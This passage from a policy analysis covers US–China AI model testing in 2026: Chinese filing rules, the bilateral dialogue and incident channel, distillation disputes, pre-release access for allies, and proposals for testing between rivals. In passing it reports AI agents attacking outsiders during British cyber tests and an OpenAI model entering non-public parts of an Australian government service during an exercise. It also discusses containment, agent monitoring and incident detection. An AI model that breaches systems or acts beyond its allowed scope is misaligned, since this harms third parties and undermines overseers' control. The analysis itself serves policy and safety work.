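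The Interim Measures apply to anyone who offers a service to the public in mainland China. They do not ban foreign models outright, but they let the authorities block a service from abroad that breaks the rules. The 2024 standard added a further obstacle by directing companies that build on someone else's model to use one already filed with the authorities. Apple's choice of partner suggests how difficult these rules are for US models. Apple used OpenAI's ChatGPT for some iPhone features elsewhere, but in February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would work with Alibaba in China.

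OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, so they have no reason to file them there. If either company did file a model, Chinese officials could examine it before its launch in China, though it might already have been on sale elsewhere for months. The company would also have to train the model to give politically acceptable answers in China, so the version officials examined might differ from the one sold in the United States.

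## The US–China dialogue of 2026 and what it says about testing

US and Chinese institutes have so far tested each other's models without an agreement between their governments. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, later said he expected the two sides to discuss how to test advanced models before release.

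### From Geneva to the Washington summit

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. US officials said they had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials said they had objected to US restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments held no second round before President Biden left office, but in November 2024 he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

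AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports Bessent as saying that the delegations were discussing guardrails and would set up a protocol of best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from non-state actors. The protocol would address who can exploit a model, and the reported plan did not mention testing. Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

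On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips, and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. Leaving chips out probably helped, since US restrictions had been China's main complaint in Geneva. By the end of the visit on 25 September, the two sides had agreed on a channel.

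### What the two texts say

The governments published separate texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
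| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |
| Testing of models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The most visible difference is the name used for the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, as does *Urgent* (2026), a short report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

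If "AI" and "SI" both mean AI in general, as they do in the Trump administration's usage, the difference is only stylistic. But it could matter if an official had to decide quickly whether to use the channel, because someone could argue that an accident involving a small or outdated model is an AI incident but not an "SI incident".

The dates also differ slightly, since an October meeting would have satisfied the White House text but not the Chinese one. The November meeting is the "next" exchange in both texts, so the governments may have counted their September talks as the first.

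Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough and what the governments would tell each other. The two governments also agreed at the same summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI agent that broke into a military network could fall under either channel or both.

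The agreement seems to have left most of the practical work undone. A week after the summit, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as a future U.S. proposal.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Testing before release became a public part of the dialogue in a speech Bessent prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced ...". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that he also expected them to exchange practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he also said that either country should be able to alert the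 other promptly to serious incidents involving its models.

The commitment on testing is weak. Bessent described an expectation but set no date and named no participating institute. China has not publicly confirmed the commitment. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that China's own summary of the dialogue did not list testing as a subject.

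The two governments might also mean different things by testing before release. China's mandatory checks deal mostly with the content a model produces for the public, while CAISI concentrates on abilities such as hacking. Each side could satisfy Bessent's wording by describing its existing procedures, but neither government would then learn how the other measures dangerous abilities.

Even a basic exchange of this kind could correct some mistakes. In a CBS interview in early November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want regulation to put the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). But Chinese law has required security assessments of some public AI services since 2023.

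### What came of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they had discussed superintelligence and agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails". He added that they had not discussed what the minimum would be. The phrase commits neither country to anything specific, because a guardrail could be anything from a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons to a compulsory test before release.

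On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. He could still accept an exchange of testing practices, which requires no new rules. Requiring US companies to pass an agreed test before release would be much harder to reconcile with that position.

The other reported result, which Bessent described to CNBC on 20 November, was an agreement between the leaders that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions", then saying that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second wording would not rule out a drone that picks its own targets in a small operation.

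The Shenzhen agreement is broader but vaguer than the one Biden and Xi made on nuclear weapons. More than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not require anyone to test a model before its public release.

The two countries continued to compete over technology while holding talks. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations can rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi also met Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, in Shenzhen. That meeting produced no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*.

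It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date. The governments may regard the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But the leaders had only an hour and also had to cover trade, farm exports and Iran, which left little time for the details of testing. In his reported remarks to CNBC afterwards, Bessent discussed military decisions and chips but did not mention testing.

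Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. They already have tariff cuts to settle there.

### Sharing methods, results or access

"Cooperation on testing" can mean exchanging methods, exchanging results or giving the other country access to a model. A government could agree to one of these and refuse the others.

Governments exchange methods when they tell each other how to run a test, for example which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow and how to keep an agent from reaching the internet. Bessent's "best practices" are this kind of exchange. Much of this knowledge is already public, and American and Chinese testers use some of the same software and hacking puzzles.

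An official exchange would therefore add most if it covered things that testers keep private. But some of these are dangerous to share, such as a technique that brings out a model's best hacking performance, which would also help an attacker. Containment is probably the easiest subject to start with. A Chinese laboratory that learned how agents came to attack outsiders during American and British tests in the summer of 2026 would gain little commercially, and its own agents would be less likely to attack someone in the United States.

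CAISI and Shanghai AI Lab already exchange results in public by publishing what they find when they test released models from each other's countries. They have no known arrangement to exchange findings about unreleased models. If CAISI learned that a new American model could break into a common type of power-station controller, a warning would help Chinese engineers protect their power stations, but it would also tell Beijing how capable the model was and where to look for the flaw. Bessent's sentence about practices would not require the United States to share that finding.

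The incident channel comes closer to sharing results. If an American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, a useful alert to Beijing would have to describe roughly what the model had done. But if a model performed alarmingly well inside a properly contained test, there would be no incident to report, so its government could stay silent.

Neither the September texts nor Bessent's remarks on the dialogue offer access, which would let the other country's testers run the model themselves. The White House's request to keep new models even from British testers became public while Xi was in the United States. Proposals for the two countries to test each other's models have come from outside government.

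By early December 2026, the US government had said it expected an exchange of methods, but the Chinese government had not publicly confirmed this. Neither government had announced an agreement to exchange results from unreleased models or to give access to them.

### How much the dialogue could achieve

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in Washington, suggested that cooperation could start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He warned that distrust between the governments could slow progress. Exchanging testing methods would fit his suggestion well, because two institutes can compare how they score a public test without discussing any secret model.

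China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, spoke at the same event as Bessent and also argued for cooperation on AI governance. He said cooperation might not solve every problem, but that no problem could be solved without it. Neither government wants cooperation to slow its companies down. Bessent did not commit to limiting AI development, and in September China's foreign ministry dismissed calls to slow frontier models. An exchange on testing is therefore more likely than a joint limit on development, because each country can improve its tests without delaying a launch.

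George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, was more cautious. He told Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that starting there could build trust. On that view, a soybean deal could help the AI talks, but it could also let both leaders show results while postponing AI.

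Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow offer a model for communicating in a crisis, but that the incident channel has a more basic problem: the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an AI incident deserves a warning or how to respond to one. He feared that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

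In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its officials would have seen an intrusion from an American company and had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered it. The public statements on the channel don't specify whether such a case would require an alert, who would send it or what the recipient should do next.

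An alert also depends on someone noticing the incident. In July, UK AISI took three days to detect its agents' activity, even though it was running the tests. Governments could therefore make the alert system more useful by exchanging methods for monitoring agents during tests, even if they never shared results.

Bessent told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks, and that the best defence was for US laboratories to keep their lead. If he is right about the attacks, the United States would benefit from better safeguard tests in China, particularly for open-weight models. But US officials who see the US lead as the main defence will hesitate to share anything that might also help Chinese developers build stronger models. Sharing tests of safeguards and containment carries less of that risk than sharing tests of hacking ability, because a developer can use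 good hacking tasks to train a model to hack better.

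## Why access before release has stayed among allies

By December 2026 Britain had tested several unreleased American models, while no Chinese institute was known to have tested one. Rivalry alone doesn't explain this pattern, because most US allies don't get these models either, and in September the White House asked two companies to withhold new models even from Britain. Chinese developers who publish their weights within days of a launch are also not known to have let a foreign institute test a model beforehand.

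### Whether a test leaks the model

A tester collects a model's answers, and a developer can train another model on them, which is called distillation. If a Chinese institute passed those answers to a Chinese developer, an American company might have helped a competitor without getting anything in return.

The 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a rough idea of how many answers a government test produces. The US institute made 400 attempts at its hacking puzzles with at most 100 messages in each, or at most 40,000 requests. The British institute had 47 cyber tasks, which would have taken up to 47,000 requests at ten attempts each with the same message limit. If the 1,166 biology questions needed ten requests each because the model was using software to answer them, they would add about 12,000, for a total of roughly 100,000. Tests of software skills and safeguards would add more, but many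 attempts ended long before the limit, so the true total is probably not much higher.

The accusations of distillation involve much larger numbers. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later published two counts for Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the June count, and Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives the September count.

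| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of a 100,000-request test |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 288 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 1,510 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. At Alibaba's alleged peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, the whole test would equal about 48 minutes of traffic.

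DeepSeek is the exception. Its alleged campaign collected 150,000 answers, only 50% more than the test. Either that many well-chosen answers are useful, or Anthropic caught only part of the traffic. The requests suggest that a small number can be useful. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer and to grade other answers against a rubric. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning as well.

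The depth of access matters more than the number of requests, because a tester who can read the model's own reasoning, as British testers have done, already has what DeepSeek and Moonshot were allegedly trying to reconstruct. The subject of the tests also matters. Anthropic found that all three campaigns in February targeted coding, tool use and the ability to work through long tasks, and a long hacking test produces detailed records of these skills.

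The risk is smaller for most models because a distiller can buy the same answers through a reseller once the model is on sale. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. A dishonest tester would therefore gain only a head start of days or weeks. This argument doesn't apply to a model like Mythos 5.1, which only approved organisations can use. A test might be a rival's easiest way to get any answers from such a model.

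### The evidence and the Chinese replies

Anthropic said it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It linked the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched details in the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and matched the timing of the MiniMax traffic to that company's published product plans. Anthropic did not release the underlying records, and it has an interest in the conclusion because it argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, telling a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security.

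In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the accusation official. Their paper, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), named six Chinese firms and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. An American official who accepts that judgement will assume that a Chinese state institute might pass on what it learns from testing.

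Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025. It also says that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. Moonshot would therefore have had less than three weeks of access, and the data could have helped only late in training. If the claim is right, Chinese developers can use new material very quickly, and a head start of a few weeks matters more than it seems.

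China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed the advisory as smears (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

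The ministry is right that distillation itself is normal, as Anthropic and the US agencies acknowledge. They object to the fake accounts and to the evasion of limits on who may use the models. The ministry's reported comparison with American companies that train on open-weight Chinese models addresses only part of this complaint, because those companies don't need fake accounts.

The dispute also makes ordinary testing harder. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive requests concentrated on a few skills, which a benchmark run closely resembles. The US agencies advise companies to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. If a company did this to a Chinese institute that was testing a released model as a customer, the institute would unknowingly publish wrong scores. Only testers approved by the developer can be confident that they are getting unaltered answers.

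Fear of distillation fits fairly well with Britain having access before release and China not, because UK AISI doesn't build frontier models, while Shanghai AI Lab builds models. It doesn't explain why Chinese developers haven't given foreign institutes such access. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within eleven days of launch, after which anyone could copy the model, so it had little to lose by letting a foreign institute query it a week or two earlier.

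### Findings that are dangerous in themselves

A test can also produce knowledge that is dangerous whether or not anyone copies the model. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. Organisations have to move to newer, post-quantum methods, which use different mathematics without these flaws. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

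They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or even the exact dates of the discoveries. A date might help a rival work out how capable a model has to be to find the same weaknesses.

In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview had helped find. One weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and the other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), neither affected any system in use. The December findings did concern cryptography in use, which probably explains why they were kept secret.

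If a Chinese institute had been testing one of these models in the same months, it could have found the same weaknesses. The Chinese government would then have had to choose between warning everyone and secretly using the weaknesses to read other countries' messages. The US government faces the same temptation to exploit what American companies report to it. Neither government could easily check what the other had done with the knowledge.

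The US government made part of the matter public. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the NSA publicly called on 2 December for a faster move to the new methods, citing private disclosures from AI companies. Chinese engineers could read that advice, but they did not get the mathematics. Partial disclosure also proved difficult. Bitcoin plunged that week, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

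Most test results are much less sensitive than this. Knowing that a model solved 13 of 40 old competition puzzles doesn't help an attacker. But access to the model lets a tester do more than run the agreed puzzles. With a helpful-only version, a tester could spend ten days searching real software for vulnerabilities and keep whatever turned up. The developer could watch for this if the test ran on its own servers, but testers of weapons knowledge have reasons not to want the developer watching.

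Scores from an unreleased model are also useful intelligence. If CAISI tested a Chinese model months before its launch, US officials would know better how far behind China was and could use this when deciding which chips to restrict. That gives Beijing a reason to refuse a test even when the model has no unusual ability to cause harm. The reason is weaker if the model will be public the following week.

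The danger of test findings explains the British case well, because the harm they can do depends on who holds them. OpenAI let British testers use GPT-6.2 Astra before release despite its hacking ability. American officials evidently trusted Britain not to use the model against the United States, and may have expected a warning if British testers found a weakness in American systems.

### What the questions reveal about the tester

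A good test question about a biological weapon reveals which step its author considers difficult. A hundred such questions, with their grading rubrics, come close to summarizing what a government knows about making the weapon and where it thinks an amateur would fail. An institute that sends them to a company's servers has to trust both the company and the government that can demand the company's records.

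Even friendly governments worry about companies reading their test questions, which is why the European Commission can make a company stop logging what evaluators do. If European officials have this concern about a company in California, US officials would be very unlikely to send their questions to a company in Beijing.

This reluctance may also explain why the hosting arrangements limited the early test of Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI may have been keeping their private tasks from the developer, although the cause could also have been technical. Once the weights are published, the institutes can run the model themselves, so the developer never sees the tasks.

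Shanghai AI Lab accepted more exposure in 2025, when it sent questions about biological and chemical weapons to American developers' servers. It presumably thought those questions were safe to reveal, but they may not cover the knowledge that matters most.

An institute may therefore lack access even though no one has refused it. A US institute that would have to show its best questions to a Chinese developer has little reason to ask for an early test, particularly if the weights will be public in a few weeks. This explains why American testers wait for Chinese weights better than it explains why Chinese testers don't get access to American models, since Chinese testers could at least ask to run public benchmarks on those.

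### Export rules

Under US export law, letting a foreigner use controlled technology can count as an export, even if the foreigner is in San Francisco. The June 2026 order applied this rule to two Anthropic models. China proposed its own controls on 16 October. The draft covers 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It would restrict deploying listed models overseas but not using them through a website, app or API, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that exporters must register such exports in advance until a final list takes effect.

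Under the Chinese draft, a developer could let a British tester send requests to an unreleased model in China, but shipping the weights to London might require a licence. The June order was stricter because it covered any use. If Washington reinstated the order, a foreign institute would need permission even for a test on the developer's own servers.

But the law came too late to explain the pattern. In 2024, when no US export control named a specific AI model, Britain was already testing American models, and no Chinese institute is known to have done so. The June order also applied the same wording to allies and rivals, including Canada and China. Canada had received access to a Mythos model earlier that month, according to *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026).

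The difference between countries came from how the government used its discretion afterwards. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 again by late July, when hardly anyone else outside the United States could. A government that wants a foreign test to happen can license it, so officials mostly use export rules to carry out decisions they have made for other reasons. The rules can still cause delay, and a company that needs a licence for each tester and each model could easily miss the few weeks available for testing before release.

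### Shared secrets and a friendly verdict

Britain and the United States have exchanged intelligence since the Second World War. They already recognise each other's security clearances, and they have rules for handling documents and contacts for when something goes wrong. In June 2026 allied agencies jointly warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, saying "the timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Adding an AI model to what these governments share is a much smaller step than building similar arrangements with Beijing from scratch.

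Allies are better able to complain to each other when access is threatened. After the White House asked companies to withhold models from Britain, Britain's AI minister lobbied in private, and the request was reportedly dropped within weeks. The United States and China have a much worse record of reaching each other. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

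When Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during British cyber tests in July 2026, UK AISI and Anthropic were able to investigate together. If the same thing had happened at an institute in Shanghai and the victim had been American, the US government would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an attack, and it might not have accepted the institute's word.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer testers from allied countries. British testers help them repair their safeguards, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have mentioned British tests when describing how carefully they prepare a release. Approval from a Chinese institute would be worth much less to a company that doesn't sell its models in China, and it could hurt the company in Washington. Lim and Kok also quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in September that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger for the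 US and the world". A company whose chief executive believes this is unlikely to offer its best model to a Chinese state laboratory.

Chinese developers also have little incentive to give CAISI access before release. CAISI's report on DeepSeek came with a statement from the US Commerce Secretary about American dominance. If Moonshot or Z.ai agreed to an early test, they could expect the results to be used in the same way, to promote their American competitors.

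Being an ally is not enough, however. Japan, France and Australia are allies with testing institutes of their own, but none is known to get unreleased American models routinely. The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of talks to get Mythos 5. Britain had a head start, and developers have acted on its testers' findings. A company gains little from sharing an unreleased model with an institute that can only repeat the company's own tests, and each extra institute adds a risk of leaks. Companies consider only governments they trust, and seem to choose among them largely by how skilled the governments' testers are.

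### Which explanations also fit the hold on British access

Fear of copying can't explain the White House request of September, because nobody accused Britain of distilling American models. Concern about revealing test questions can't explain it either, because that would make the testers hold back, and they wanted the models. Law explains the June interruption but not the September one, when the companies were under no known legal order. Existing trust between allies would lead one to expect uninterrupted access, though it does help to explain why the hold was so short.

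The explanation that fits best is that the findings themselves can be dangerous, because it matches a US official's stated aim of securing American systems before partners received the models. The cryptographic discoveries show that this concern is serious, since an unreleased model can reveal a flaw that no one can patch quickly. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they reported the weaknesses to the US government and mention no other government. If British testers had been working with the same models at the same time, they might have found the flaws before the NSA decided what to do about them.

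The official's other reason, that "they're American companies", doesn't fit any of the five explanations. By that reasoning, the US government should go first because the developer is based there, even if the model has no dangerous abilities. September is therefore a less clear test than it looks, because the White House may have been protecting its systems, asserting its authority over an industry it regards as a national asset, or both.

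For China, several of the obstacles have at least partial remedies. A developer can cap the number of requests and hide the model's reasoning, which would make a test nearly useless for distillation. Testers can leave out their secret questions. Governments can grant licences, and the incident channel agreed in September could in time give officials a contact in the other country. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two countries to accept that they share vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first.

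A country that lets a foreign institute test a model that is good at hacking has to trust the institute's government not to exploit the results. The test is meant to find out what the model can do, so the host can't remove the dangerous capabilities and still have a useful test. The US government is willing to trust Britain in this way, at least once its own agencies have examined the model, but it has no comparable reason to trust China. This lack of trust would probably keep Chinese testers away from the most capable American models even if every other obstacle disappeared.

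The risk of exposing secrets is a much weaker barrier to early testing for a Chinese model whose weights will be public within days. American testers could learn the same things from the public weights the following week. Moonshot and Z.ai would mainly be giving up control over the first news coverage, which could matter to them more than any secret in the weights.

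## What testing between rivals would require

The US government has so far spoken only of exchanging testing best practices with China. Researchers in both countries have published more ambitious ideas, but few of these include letting one country's testers examine the other's models before launch. Such a test would face two hard problems: the host might present a different or weakened model, and a few days of testing can prove very little.

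### The published proposals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared four areas of safety research on which rivals might cooperate. They considered whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other technology, or let the rival plant a backdoor. They judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and research on verification (ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it) than on shared infrastructure and evaluations.

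Part of their concern about evaluations is elicitation, or getting the best out of a model in a test, because the same methods can help a rival build a better model. For example, telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. But the ranking compares only the risks of the four areas, not their benefits, and the paper doesn't advise against cooperating on evaluations.

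Other researchers have studied how states could check that a rival is keeping an agreement to limit AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that many of the ideal technical tools did not work yet, but that more access, such as inspecting data centres in person, could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, looks at how to combine methods to offset each other's weaknesses.

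*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort. Each would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and other remote sensing, a provision borrowed from Cold War treaties. These methods are better suited to checking limits on computing power than to testing what a model can do, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show whether the model inside could hack into a power station.

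On the Chinese side, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University made the most relevant recent proposal shortly before the September summit. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods, expectations for testing before deployment, and incident reporting. Xiao proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly, and wants experts to be able to meet online or in third countries without worrying that taking part will make it harder for them to travel later. Xiao also criticised both governments, including Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

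Western and Chinese scientists have also met unofficially at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At the Venice meeting, they named verification as a possible area for cooperation, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

### Five options, from least to most exposure

| Option | What each side exposes | What it could gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions and thresholds | Which abilities worry it | Warnings that mean the same in both countries | Produces no test results |
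| Exchanged test sets | Where it expects a model to struggle | Scores it can compare | Developers can train on the tasks |
| Both sides test the same open-weight model | How skilled its testers are | A check on whether its methods agree with the rival's | Reveals little about closed models |
| Hosted test of a released closed model | More of the model than a customer sees | Answers the developer has promised not to alter | The public already has the model |
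| Hosted test of an unreleased closed model | How capable its next product is | Time to prepare | The host may present a different or weakened model |

The two governments might agree on a specific threshold, such as calling a model dangerous if it completes a 32-step simulated attack like The Last Ones in at least half of its attempts. Under that rule, the later version of Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, would count as dangerous, but the first version, which succeeded in 3 of 10, would not. Each government could apply the rule at home without showing its models to the other.

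Exchanging test sets is riskier, because a developer in the other country could train a model on the tasks. One precaution is to write tasks in matched pairs, hand over one of each pair and keep the other. If a Chinese model later solved 80 per cent of the tasks CAISI had handed over but only 50 per cent of the matching tasks it had kept, the developer would probably have trained the model on the shared tasks.

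American, British and Singaporean testers have already examined an open-weight model together, Meta's Llama 3.1. If American and Chinese testers did the same using public tasks, they would reveal less than if they exchanged private tasks. Joint testing could therefore be the better place to begin, even though it involves a real model.

A hosted test takes place on the host's premises or machines, under the host's rules. If the model is closed but already on sale, the developer can switch off its safeguards for the visiting testers without revealing much about its future products. However, only a test of an unreleased model would give the other country time to prepare.

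### Tests between competing companies

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. The tests placed models in difficult simulated situations, often in long conversations. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it compared notes because no single team can explore all the ways to design such scenarios. The published results included the finding that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than Claude, although Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise this.

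The companies then tried to make the arrangement more formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to an agreement. According to a short Chinese news item, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the agreement would have been legally binding and given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

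*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the talks reached the contracts stage before the companies dropped the deal. Ehsan blames a structural trap in voluntary safety agreements. The failure is discouraging for governments, because the proposed terms were mild and an American court could have enforced them. If a Chinese institute promised to delete American data and didn't, CAISI would have no court that could enforce the promise.

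### Outside assessors and the right to redact

Competing companies have been more willing to share unreleased models with an outsider than with each other. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR, the independent evaluator that also received transcripts of the British incident, examine their most capable internal models, and none had to show its model to a competitor. METR could read the models' raw reasoning. It first wrote private reports, and the companies approved what it could disclose. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

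In October, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

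The main dispute was over publication. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for strict control over what reviewers publish until at least early October, partly because they feared embedded reviewers would take secrets to competitors. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and banning reviewers from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it usually removed secret details and let reviewers say when it had made large cuts.

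Under METR's terms, Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions. In November, METR reported on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other AI developers move faster.

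METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. Readers know where the public evidence is incomplete, but they still have to trust METR's judgement of what they can't see. Officials in Beijing would find it much harder to trust a CAISI conclusion on those terms, and officials in Washington would have the same difficulty with a Chinese report.

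### A reciprocal test from start to finish

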